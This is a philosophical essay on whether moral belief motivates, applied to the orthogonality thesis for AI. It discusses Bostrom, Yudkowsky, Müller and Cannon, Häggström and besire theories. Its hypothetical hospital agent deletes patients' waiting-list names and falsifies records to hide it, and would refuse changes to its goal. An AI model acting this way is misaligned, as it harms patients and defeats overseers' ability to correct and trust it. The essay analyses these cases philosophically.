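Humeans often claim that any belief can be separated from any desire, in any possible mind. None of these arguments establishes that. Smith's would apply to any agent that has goals, but it allows moral beliefs to produce desires in anyone rational. Lewis's applies to any agent that follows decision theory, but it rules out one way of tying desire to belief and permits another. Sinhababu defends the Humean theory only as a truth about human beings, and says in a footnote that he thinks it isn't a necessary one.

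It is much easier to show that people sometimes have a belief without a corresponding desire, and anti-Humeans don't deny it. A general besieging a town knows that the people inside want bread, but knowing this gives him no wish to send them any. Such cases are enough to support the slogan if "knows" means knowing what people want. Humeans and anti-Humeans disagree about whether moral judgement is an exception. The Humeans' best argument is that they can explain what people do without assuming that it is. I think this gives them a modest advantage, because May shows that an exception is possible but gives no case that clearly requires one.

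If Humeans are right about people, at least one kind of intelligent mind can make moral judgements that don't motivate on their own, and it would be surprising if no machine could be like that. But it wouldn't follow that every capable machine will be, since Sinhababu's arguments are based on how human beings feel and behave. Bostrom says that his orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory.

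## How a machine could predict our values without pursuing them

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doesn't need Hume's theory of motivation because he uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Given that meaning, we can describe a machine that predicts what people want but has no concern for it, and check whether the design lacks anything the machine needs to work, without having to settle what sort of state a moral belief is. If it lacks nothing, such a machine is possible, whatever the truth about human motivation.

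### A model, a score and a search

The usual design has three parts. A *model* predicts what would happen if the agent carried out a given plan, including how people would react. A *scoring rule*, called a utility function and written U, gives each possible outcome a number. A *search* goes through the plans and picks the one that scores highest. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, gives the formula, which in plain notation is

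chosen policy = the π for which E[U given π] is highest

Here π is a policy, a plan for what to do in whatever situations arise. E is the expected value, the average score of the policy's possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a policy has a 90% chance of removing 100 names from the waiting list and a 10% chance of removing none, the expected number removed is 90.

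Any utility function U works in the formula. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong points out that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for an AI with this design, because we could swap in a different utility function and leave the planning, data analysis and calculations unchanged.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, reaches the same conclusion by imagining aliens who offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would need to know how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer only those two questions, and Yudkowsky describes it as "constructed entirely out of is-questions". If it took a person apart for the atoms, it would have concluded only that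 this would lead to more paperclips, so it wouldn't be disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life.

A cognitivist may object that "killing people is wrong" states a fact too. Yudkowsky avoids this dispute by separating out what he calls simple facts, which we can state without ranking anything as better or worse, and the agent needs only those facts.

According to the strong form of Yudkowsky's thesis, wanting paperclips for their own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of making them. On this view, the unpaid agent wouldn't have to be slightly defective, such as being too dim to notice that paperclips are pointless and so worse at planning than people who make them for money. The thesis requires only that at least one agent be possible for each goal, not that every design can have every goal. Yudkowsky mentions one design, AIXI-tl, that could care about nothing except its own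 sensory data, such as a reward signal.

### The waiting list in numbers

For the hospital agent, suppose that

U = names removed − λ × predicted disapproval

Predicted disapproval is the share of the staff that the agent expects to object, from 0 to 1. λ (lambda) is how many fewer names the agent would accept removing to avoid an objection from the entire staff. The model predicts that treating patients will remove 100 names and draw disapproval of 0.02, and that deletion will remove 900 names and draw disapproval of 0.98. Treatment therefore scores 100 − 0.02λ, and deletion scores 900 − 0.98λ.

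| λ | Score for treatment | Score for deletion | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | Deletes |
| 500 | 90 | 410 | Deletes |
| 833⅓ | 83⅓ | 83⅓ | Either |
| 1,000 | 80 | −80 | Treats |

The two scores are equal when 0.96λ = 800, so the agent switches to treatment only when λ exceeds about 833. Its predictions are the same in every row, so even an agent with λ at 0 predicts that 98% of the staff would object. Training the model on the minutes of a thousand more staff meetings could improve its forecasts, but it wouldn't change λ, because λ isn't a forecast. A spiteful agent with λ at −1,000 could use the same model to find out what would upset people most.

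Disapproval can affect what the agent does even when λ is zero. Suppose that staff who object can restore the names from a backup. If the chance that they will do so is above about 89%, deletion will remove fewer than 100 names on average, and the agent will treat patients instead. It will look just like an agent that cares what the staff think, but it would delete the names if the backup were lost.

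A λ of 1,000 wouldn't make the agent care about patients either. Suppose the search finds a third plan, to delete the 900 names at night and falsify the records so that only 1% of the staff will ever object. That plan scores 890, against 80 for treatment. The agent may know that the staff would be appalled if they found out, but this U counts only the objections the agent expects them to make. The programmers could have written a U that counted the objections people would make if they knew everything. The model might be able to predict those too, but the programmers would still have to choose the better U themselves.

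Reasoning with an agent like this as if it were a colleague would not change its choice, though people are tempted to try. They could truthfully tell it that treating patients also shortens the list, but treatment shortens it by 100 names, not 900. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* recommends forgetting about persuasion and picturing a time machine that emits whatever electromagnetic pulses lead to the most paperclips. This device is much like the Outcome Pump, which had no beliefs about its user. The hospital agent has accurate beliefs about everyone in the building, but it gives their wishes no more weight than the pump did.

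At no point, however, does the agent judge that deletion is wrong. It has knowledge of wants and could have knowledge of usage, but the design works without any moral judgement. An internalist can therefore accept every part of it. The construction shows that a machine could behave as the slogan describes, but not that a machine could judge an act to be wrong and remain indifferent. (Yudkowsky accepts that his thesis contradicts the view that knowing what is right must motivate anything that knows it, and lists several ways of resolving the conflict.)

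### If some beliefs do motivate

Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false and some moral beliefs motivate action without any desire.

- **Overriding desires.** The agent might have the motivating belief and also have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh it.
- **Missing beliefs.** An agent could be as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
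- **Alien minds.** It might be possible to build a very intelligent system that has nothing much like human beliefs or desires, and to make it pursue any goal.

All three possibilities would leave us with a dangerous machine, but they don't all support the slogan. An agent with an overriding desire does care, though not enough. It resembles the agent in the table with λ at 500, which gives some weight to the staff's objections but still deletes the names. If the alien system has no beliefs, it is odd to say that it knows what we want. Only an agent with missing beliefs fits the slogan as people usually mean it, because it knows what humans want but lacks whatever further belief would have moved it. This possibility amounts to denying the bridging premise.

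Bostrom also considers the possibility that there are objective moral facts, and that anybody who fully understands them is bound to act on them. He replies that full understanding might require some faculty that an agent can lack while being excellent at prediction and planning. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no view on that, but says that the man needn't be unintelligent, since he could be extremely good at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

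The thesis has exceptions. An agent with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold complicated goals. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down. Neither exclusion rules out the goal in the hospital example, "as few names as possible", which is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

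### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill in pursuing goals, which makes his thesis easier to defend. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that he and others then rely on a different meaning when they explain why AI is dangerous. They set out the standard argument as two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on some reading, but that people who defend the first mean *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while the second is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

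Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence alone would not make an AI dangerous. Game-playing programs already have superhuman amounts of it and threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world outside the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to take that world into account, including the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps having to decide what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous AI would have to think like the general, and they ask why an AI that can reconsider so much would never reconsider its goal.

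Müller and Cannon imagine an extremely capable Go program. People who fear AI expect it to have thoughts such as "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the line isn't arbitrary, because all the thoughts on the dangerous side help the program win. It considers its power supply and its opponents' psychology for the same reason it considers its next move. He also distinguishes being able to think about a claim from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent program could think about anything we can. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept some claims, such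 as that the moon is made of green cheese, because they are false.

How the program responds to a moral claim then depends on what the claim means. One claim on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says that if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false and the program will recognize this. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure in the world, the program can agree, respond with something like "Yes, but so what", and carry on.

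Like Bensinger, Häggström thinks that an AI would judge any change of goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems would nearly always keep its original goal. The hospital agent would likewise refuse an offer to raise its λ from 0 to 1,000, because it would foresee that its later self would remove 100 names instead of 900, and it would judge that outcome by its present λ of 0. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the maximiser switched to preserving ecosystems, and offered to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the maximiser would change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

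People do revise their goals, and Müller and Cannon say that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this and stop. A Humean can explain this, because such a person would also want friends, sleep and some respect from the neighbours, and could give up the counting for the sake of those. An agent with a single U has no other goal to weigh against it, so the human case doesn't tell us what such an agent would do.

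Häggström's reply is weaker on the meaning of moral words. People who say that killing is wrong don't mean that it lowers their own score, and they don't usually mean that it breaks one of the Ten Commandments. His program understands these two substitutes for the moral claim, but neither motivates it. A philosopher who thinks that moral knowledge motivates will say that the program hasn't yet considered the claim itself.

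Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if there were an objective morality, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and if knowing it compelled such an agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. The third condition is stronger than ordinary internalism, which requires only some motivation. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal such as making paperclips.

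Müller and Cannon briefly consider whether an AI could recognise that its goals were wrong without being motivated to change them. They think this idea would need a lot of defence, and ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation is possible and, if so, whether it would be a threat. That is a fair question, but the slogan is about an agent that lacks *moral* motivation, which may still have many other motivations, as the hospital agent does.

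### Whether a working mind could keep knowledge and values apart

More recently, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel objected to the design itself. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), he argues that no real intelligence could consist of a neutral model and a separate scoring rule, and calls the separation "highly unrealistic". In animals, knowledge and values evolved together and are hard to tell apart. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the bitterness is both a bad experience and a prediction that the berry is poisonous. Even sight picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background.

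Values of this kind act as filters for relevance, and Heylighen thinks that a mind without them would never finish thinking. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. If an AI writes a 500-word answer and chooses each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, too many for any computer to score. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the old problem in AI of getting a machine to ignore what doesn't matter. Heylighen concludes that an agent trying to maximise only one thing would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities long before it became a threat. He thinks language models avoid this because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and pick up human values in the process.

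The arithmetic shows that nothing could apply the formula by checking every policy. But chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, and they aim only at checkmate. They save time by estimating which positions tend to lead to a win, so their filters for relevance serve their own goal. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts work only in narrow fields, and he may be right that a general agent would need much richer ones, but it doesn't follow that these have to be *our* values. The hospital agent must ignore the colour of the walls and attend to the booking system, and an interest in short lists would make it do so.

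Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the objection. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on their book's website, they say that real AIs don't have cleanly separated parts for predicting and for choosing. Good prediction takes planning, because someone trying to predict the physical world may have to design an experiment, and may realise halfway through that it needs stronger magnets. But they claim that predicting and choosing are judged by different standards. Minds become more alike as they get better at predicting, since there is only one world to check their predictions against, but they needn't become more alike as they get better at achieving things. For example, two generals can both be skilled and still fight on opposite sides of a war.

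Some recent work in robotics comes close to the three-part design. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, researchers train a system on how its surroundings respond to its actions, and only afterwards give it a goal. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as near-optimal behaviour for any reward function supplied later, with no further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out one family of methods in which the system first learns about each policy through objectives "entirely independent of reward signals". The system then combines this knowledge with the new reward and chooses the policy with the highest value, as in Arbital's formula.

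This approach has worked on humanoid bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced Meta Motivo, a simulated humanoid that can imitate a movement, reach a pose or pursue a reward function without training for that task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) did the same with a real robot, the Unitree G1. Researchers can thus use the same knowledge to pursue many different goals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge and goals are inseparable.

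The evidence is mixed, though. *BFM-Zero* also used some reward shaping, so its training wasn't entirely free of goals, and Meta Motivo learned partly from recordings of human movement. Other systems learn a neural model of their world and plan with it while they train on a particular task. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, report that these models are generally tied to that task, much as Heylighen would expect. They addressed this by making the reward prediction depend on only one part of the model, which let it adapt to new reward functions of a suitable kind. Knowing how to keep a robot upright is also very different from knowing what people value.

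Armstrong's argument doesn't require separate parts inside one mind. Suppose an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions, is connected to a much simpler agent that wants a short waiting list. The agent asks what each plan would lead to and picks the one that leaves the fewest names on it. Together, the two plan as well as a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that nobody could build an Oracle. A critic could reply that a system wise enough to give the answers would see what they were for and refuse, but this would have to be true of every possible Oracle, including one trained to answer any question.

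These arguments are about what could exist, though they are easily mistaken for forecasts. The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* complains that Armstrong's wording encourages readers to go from the claim that few combinations of high intelligence and goals are impossible to the claim that all of them are about equally likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of our choosing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously than most. In its version, training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Heylighen could accept that and still maintain that a machine which learns from human writing will probably pick up human values along with the facts. Whether it does depends on how training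 works, which we can't learn by describing a possible agent.

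## Besires and other theories on which moral belief moves us

A machine that consists of a model, a scoring rule and a search can work without judging that anything is wrong. If the hospital agent nevertheless comes to think that deleting the names would be wrong, anti-Humeans expect it to have some motive to leave them alone, even if nobody gave it a desire to behave well. They have several theories about why, which are easy to confuse but fail in different ways.

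Suppose Ruth has promised to visit a friend in hospital. It is pouring with rain, but she thinks she ought to go anyway. Besire theorists hold that thinking this is itself a way of wanting to go. Other anti-Humeans hold that she has an ordinary belief, which moves her to go, and that any desire to go comes from that belief. Another possibility is that wanting to go simply consists in believing that she has a reason to. Or any belief, not just a moral one, may be able to move people without help from a desire.

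### A belief and a desire in one state

Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, traces the word "besire" to J. E. J. Altham's essay "The Legacy of Emotivism" (1986), which appeared in a volume on A. J. Ayer. Ayer was an emotivist, a non-cognitivist who thought that people who call an act wrong are expressing a feeling about it. Besires would keep the emotivist's explanation of why moral judgements move people, while allowing that the judgements can be mistaken. (The idea is older than the word, and philosophers often find a version of it in papers John McDowell wrote in the 1970s.)

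Park (2013), in *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, sets out the theory carefully before attacking it. Someone who besires that it is right to save a drowning child believes that it is right and desires to act as if that were true. People in this state tend to save the child, praise anyone else who does, and condemn a strong swimmer who stands and watches. To act, they need the opportunity and some idea of how to do it, but no further desire.

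A Humean could accept all of this as a description of a good person, but not the claim that neither the belief nor the desire can exist without the other. Nick Zangwill, a critic of the theory, treats that claim as essential to it.

Simon Blackburn raised a different worry in *Ruling Passions* (1998). In his example, some boys at a boarding school tease a shy newcomer. We want to say that they noticed his shyness as well as anyone did and responded to it cruelly. Blackburn argues that if noticing and responding are a single state, we can say only that the boys didn't see what kinder boys saw. Edwards imagines a teacher who asks the boys what they noticed. They answer that the newcomer blushes and looks at the floor, and the teacher then talks to them about their attitude to this. What the boys notice and their attitude to it can be different sides of one state, so the teacher can criticise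 the attitude while accepting that they noticed the shyness.

A besire theorist could answer more simply that the boys have the ordinary belief "He blushes easily" but lack the besire "It would be cruel to tease him." This only partly answers Blackburn's complaint, because it still doesn't allow that the boys knew they were being cruel and had no inclination to stop. But it confines besires to moral judgements, which is where the theory needs them.

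### Beliefs that lead to desires

Nagel thought that a desire reached by deliberation need not help produce the action. If Ruth sets off because of her promise, we can truthfully say that she wanted to go, but perhaps only because she set off for that reason. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes Nagel's remark that such a desire is "only a logically necessary condition". On this view, Ruth's acting for that reason entails that she had the desire, but the desire doesn't help bring the action about.

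Jonathan Dancy took this further in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Practical Reality* (2000). For him, wanting to do something just is having a motive to do it, so the want can't also supply the motive. Ruth's motive comes from her beliefs about how things are, with her friend alone on the ward, and how they would be if she went. Dancy also thought that a belief could move someone without help on one occasion and fail to move them on another.

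This last point separates Dancy's view from the besire theory. On his view, Ruth's belief and her motive are two things, and on a bad day she could have the belief without the motive. Dancy and Nagel must then explain the difference between a good day and a bad one. If the difference is a desire, the Humeans are right that belief alone doesn't motivate.

*Belief and Motivation* (2013) argues instead that rationality requires people to be motivated to do what they believe they have most reason to do, and that they can meet this requirement by exercising their capacity for rational agency. When they aren't motivated, presumably something interferes with that capacity. Humeans will suspect that the capacity is just a standing desire to act on reasons. But people also need a capacity to draw conclusions from their beliefs, as in Smith's example of the rained-off match, and nobody thinks that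 capacity is another belief. So it isn't obvious that the capacity to move from a belief to a motive must be a desire.

### Desires that consist of beliefs

The besire theory posits a special kind of mental state to account for morality, whereas Alex Gregory's theory covers all desires. Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, argues that wanting to do something just is believing that you have a reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of the action. If you have lost your old scarf and believe this is a reason to buy a new one, then having that belief is the same thing as wanting to buy one. "Desire" and "belief about a reason" are two names for the same state, much as two people might have different names for the same penknife because they use different blades.

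One attraction is that both sides could keep the claims they care about most. Humeans could still say that only desires motivate, and cognitivists could still say that moral judgements are beliefs that can motivate. Another is that the view fits the way people's desires respond to evidence. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory once saw a trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* that made the film look thrilling, but reviewers and friends had said it was terrible, and he didn't much want to see it. *The King's Speech* looked dull, but the same kinds of source had praised it, and he went to some trouble to see it. In both cases his desires followed his beliefs about the film rather than how it looked to him.

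Appetites and cravings are harder to fit into the theory. Gregory separates the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, and points out that someone on a religious fast may have the feeling without the desire. His example of a craving is Amy, a heroin addict who thinks she has very little reason to take the drug but takes it anyway. He suggests that a weak desire may move her far more than it should, or a drive that isn't a desire may compel her, or both. Any of these could be true of addicts. But if we can reclassify every craving that conflicts with someone's view of their reasons, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory.

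Gregory mainly aims to defend the view against objections, and in this paper he leaves Lewis's theorem aside. Archer's *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?* raises one objection to Gregory's version and another to any theory that identifies desires with beliefs.

### If every belief can motivate

Bromwich thinks that all beliefs can motivate by themselves, so she rejects the demand to explain what is special about moral beliefs. People make that demand because other beliefs, such as the belief that flatback turtles live in the sea, don't seem to move anybody to do anything. On her view, believing something partly consists in being disposed to act, think, feel and expect as if it were true. Her example is Margot, who supposedly believes that flatbacks are an endangered marine turtle. It is hard to see in what sense Margot believes this, because she shakes her head when a colleague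 asks if she knew they were endangered, remarks that she had no idea any marine turtles were dying out, and doesn't expect an article about flatbacks to mention it.

Humeans can agree, because they can say that people act on these dispositions only when they have a suitable desire. Bromwich therefore looks for something that belief can make people do without such a desire, and chooses answering a question. Suppose David believes that the knives and forks are on the table, and says yes when Carole asks him whether they are. A Humean will say that David wants to be honest or helpful. Bromwich replies that David may only need to *lack* any desire to mislead Carole or ignore her.

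At this point she calls it a tie. She tries to break it by imagining that David hears the question, knows the answer and stays silent. A Humean could say that he simply had no desire to speak, but most of us would assume that he had some desire not to, such as a wish to give Carole the silent treatment. If the Humean says that everybody has a standing desire to cooperate in conversation, Bromwich points to three-year-olds, who will admit to having jam on their hands and are unlikely to have a desire as sophisticated as that. (They may well have simpler ones, such as wanting to please the person asking.)

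Bromwich also draws on a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had people do dull tasks, such as filling a tray with spools, emptying it and filling it again. Some participants were then paid one dollar, and others twenty, to tell the next participant that the tasks were interesting. Afterwards, those paid one dollar rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid twenty did. Festinger's explanation was that conflicting thoughts are unpleasant, and that one dollar, unlike twenty, was too little to excuse the lie, so the people who got it eased the conflict by changing their minds about the tasks. Bromwich concludes that it is difficult to go on believing something while acting as if it were false, even for someone with no particular desire to act on the belief.

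Later psychologists proposed that the discomfort comes from a desire to see oneself as consistent or moral, which would support the Humean view. Bromwich answers that these theories fit the later experiments less well than Festinger's theory does. But Festinger compared the urge to remove the conflict with hunger and thirst, which Humeans already count as sources of desire, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute.

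### Depression and three ways of separating belief from motive

Some months later Ruth is severely depressed, and her friend is back in hospital. When Ruth's sister asks her whether she ought to visit, Ruth says of course she ought, and seems to mean it. But she has no inclination to go, and stays in bed.

Smith uses cases of this kind against besires in *The Moral Problem*. He takes them from Michael Stocker, who wrote in 1979 about the various "depressions" that can remove people's motivation while leaving their values unchanged. If Ruth still believes she ought to go but has no desire to, her belief and her desire were never a single state. Smith's own weakened internalism is compatible with the example because he can say that Ruth's illness has made her practically irrational.

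Park illustrates Zangwill's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone being ill, with two people who are equally sure that it is wrong to take a bribe. Both are rational and neither is depressed, yet one refuses the bribe and the other takes it. Zangwill thinks the best explanation is a difference in some separate desire. One person's motivation can also vary over time. In Edwards's example, John sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti on Tuesday and is eager to give money to Oxfam, but his phone is dead. On Wednesday he still thinks he should give but hardly feels like doing it. Zangwill (2008), in *The indifference argument*, also maintains that internalists can't rescue their position by calling indifferent people irrational. If he is right, Smith's weakened version is in trouble as well.

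Park uses ordinary changes in the body to argue that a belief and the desire to act on it have different causes and must be different states. In his example, you are thirsty and believe there is water in the fridge, so you want to open it. On the way you find a bottle on the table and drink that. You still believe there is water in the fridge, but you no longer want to open it. Park adds that the belief and the desire vary in strength for different reasons. A person with poor eyesight who badly needs water may be unsure whether there is any in the fridge but desperate to look, while someone who has just had a drink may be certain there is some and not care.

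This is the weakest of the three arguments. Besire theorists make a claim about moral judgements, so they can agree that beliefs about fridges are not besires. To refute them, Park would need a bodily change that removed someone's motive to save a drowning child but left the moral belief in place. Exhaustion might do this, but that would repeat Smith's example. Park also cites a study in which part of a rat's brain became active when the rat chose between actions with different rewards. Park suggests that scientists may one day find a region in people that is active when they want to save the child but not when they merely believe they should, though this is still only a prediction.

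The example is inconclusive even against Bromwich, who does think the belief about the fridge can motivate. Park accepts that after your drink you would still say yes if someone asked whether there was water in the fridge. He attributes this to a new desire, whereas Bromwich would say the same belief is still motivating you.

### What besire theorists can reply

One reply is that Ruth no longer makes her earlier judgement. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that people who aren't moved by a moral belief haven't fully grasped its content. Bromwich objects that Smith merely asserts that depression leaves people's moral views unchanged, when many studies have found that it affects thinking as well as motivation. Depressed people have irrational thoughts and see themselves, their surroundings and their future as worse than they are.

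Park asks what mental state Ruth is in, if not moral belief, when she sincerely says that she ought to go. She takes it to be a belief, and Park thinks she is better placed than Tenenbaum to know. This isn't conclusive, because sincere people sometimes misjudge their own minds. But the research Bromwich cites doesn't show that Ruth has lost her moral belief either. Someone who judges herself too harshly is likely to lie in bed thinking that she is a terrible friend. She would still be making a moral judgement, though a distorted one.

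Besire theorists can make better use of Ruth's guilt if they say that she still has the motive but something outweighs it. We might expect someone with no inclination to visit to forget about it, but Ruth can't. Park suggests that besire theorists could answer Zangwill in a similar way. A besire could vary both in how confident the person is and in how strongly it moves them. The man who took the bribe was as confident as the woman who refused it, but his besire was weaker, and he wanted the money more.

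This explains every case in which some motivation remains. But if the strength of a besire can fall while the person's confidence stays the same, besire theorists should explain why it can fall almost to zero but never reach it. They can always suppose that a faint motive remains in someone who shows no sign of one, but they would be doing so to save the theory. Humeans can similarly suppose a faint desire behind any action that seems not to need one.

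Gregory answers the argument from depression by distinguishing desire from motivation. His example is Sally, a smoker who knows that she has very good reasons to stop. It would be astonishing if she said she preferred to carry on, so she does want to stop, but wanting to doesn't get her to do it. Gregory compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. Ruth could therefore believe that she has a reason to visit, and so want to, without having any motivation to go. This keeps the belief and the desire together, as his theory requires. But internalists hoped to connect moral judgement with motivation, and Gregory's answer allows someone to make the judgement without being motivated.

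Edwards tries to defend besires by distinguishing four varieties. He uses the word for any single state that could explain both why moral judgements are objective and why they motivate, so a besire in his sense need not be both a belief and a desire.

| Edwards's variety | What the state is | Must it motivate? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A belief and a desire at once | Yes |
| Belief | A special belief that can motivate without a desire | Not necessarily |
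| Desire | A special desire that also represents how things are | Yes |
| Neither | Some other state that does both jobs | Not necessarily |

He suggests an emotion such as pity for the last variety. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has argued that someone who says "She is pitiful" while feeling pity expresses a feeling that moves them to act, and also says something true or false.

Critics usually have the first variety in mind, and Edwards is right that a case like Ruth's doesn't refute a theory on which besires needn't motivate. If hers is a special belief that can move her but sometimes doesn't, she could keep it throughout her illness. But Dancy said nearly the same about ordinary moral beliefs, and this version gives up the claim that made besires a problem for the slogan. Only the varieties that must motivate rule out an agent that judges deletion wrong and is wholly indifferent to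 it, and cases of depression count against those varieties.

### The hospital agent's forecast and its judgement

The hospital agent believes that the staff would object to deleting the names. This is a belief about people, and besire theorists have no reason to think it contains a desire. Nagel and Dancy would expect the belief to restrain the agent only if the agent took the objections as a reason not to delete the names. On Gregory's theory too, the agent wants to avoid the objections only if it believes they count against deletion, and it can predict them perfectly without believing that.

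Bromwich is the exception, because she thinks even this belief can motivate by itself. But it disposes the agent only to act as if the staff would object. Her example is Mary, who believes there is a fire in the kitchen. Mary could call the fire brigade, smother the flames with a damp tea towel, or jump up and down screaming, and her belief doesn't determine which. Similarly, an agent could act as if the staff would object by deleting the names at three in the morning and hiding the evidence.

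So all four theories allow a machine to know what people want and have no motive to give it to them. They conflict with the slogan only if the machine makes a moral judgement of its own. If it judges that deletion is wrong, then on the strict besire theory it must have some motive to leave the names alone. Nagel and Dancy would expect it to have one if its capacity to act on reasons works, but its designers may have failed to build that capacity.

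Gregory's theory leaves a larger gap between moral belief and motivation than it seems to, because the reasons he has in mind needn't be moral. The agent might judge that deletion is wrong but think that this gives it no reason to act, as an atheist can agree that eating pork breaks a religious law and see no reason to avoid it. The agent would then have no desire to spare the names. Or it might have no desires in Gregory's sense. He allows that simple animals may have only drives, and treats talk of what cars and computers "want" as loose. If a drive pushed the agent towards short lists, it would delete the names without believing that it had a reason to.

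Bromwich holds that someone who believes an act is right is disposed to do it. But her detailed argument, which is about David's answer to Carole, supports only a disposition to say yes when asked. An agent that answered "Yes, deletion is wrong" whenever anyone asked would have that disposition even if it went on deleting.

Even the strict besire theory guarantees only that the agent has some motive against deletion, not that the motive is strong enough to make a difference. The agent could end up like the one with λ at 500, which gave the staff's objections some weight and still deleted the names.

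## Virtue as a kind of knowledge

Philosophers who think virtue is knowledge make a stronger claim than besire theorists do. They hold that a good person and an indifferent one can look at the same waiting list and see different things, and that anyone who fully saw what the good person sees would leave the names where they are. On this view, the indifferent person has missed something about the patients, even if they can describe the list well.

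### Doing wrong knowingly

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that virtue is knowledge and that nobody does wrong willingly. In the *Protagoras*, he compares people who give in to a nearby pleasure with people who misjudge the size of things because some are closer. Both make a mistake that better measurement would correct. Most of us find this hard to accept, because we can remember knowing what we ought to do and doing something else.

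Aristotle wanted to keep part of Socrates's view without denying that people act against their better judgment. He thought that a weak-willed person knows what is right only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk knows things. A drunk man can recite Empedocles's verses, and a beginner can string together the sentences of a science without yet knowing it. So when a man says "I shouldn't be doing this" and carries on, his words don't prove that he fully knows it.

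### What a kind person notices

John McDowell gave this view its best-known modern form, beginning with a reply to Philippa Foot. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Foot (1972) had argued that moral judgements resemble advice to someone with a particular aim. "Take the early train" is good advice if you want to be in London by noon, but gives you no reason to take it if you don't. Similarly, Foot thought that someone who cares nothing for other people's welfare may have no reason to be moral, and needn't be irrational.

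In his reply to Foot, "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), McDowell agrees that the uncaring person needn't be irrational. But he denies that a kind person's reason to help depends on a desire that the uncaring person lacks. The kind person does want to help, but, as with Nagel's motivated desires, we can say so only because we already know why they helped, and their reason lies in how they see the situation. Bakhurst still defends this answer in *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022).

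McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts from the fact that we can rely on a kind person to act kindly when the situation calls for it. A lioness defending her cubs is reliable too, but McDowell thinks she acts from blind instinct. The kind person acts *because* the situation calls for it, and so must be aware, each time, that it does. Someone who reliably gets such things right has knowledge, and McDowell compares this ability to perception. The kind person doesn't need to have the word "kind", as long as they think of what they do as "the thing to do".

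So far this shows only that kindness requires knowledge. To show that kindness *is* the knowledge, McDowell adds that what the kind person notices must be their whole reason for acting. A man who visits a sick colleague so that people will think well of him isn't showing kindness. If the kind person's sensitivity explains their kind acts on its own, and a virtue is whatever explains the acts that show it, then the sensitivity is the virtue.

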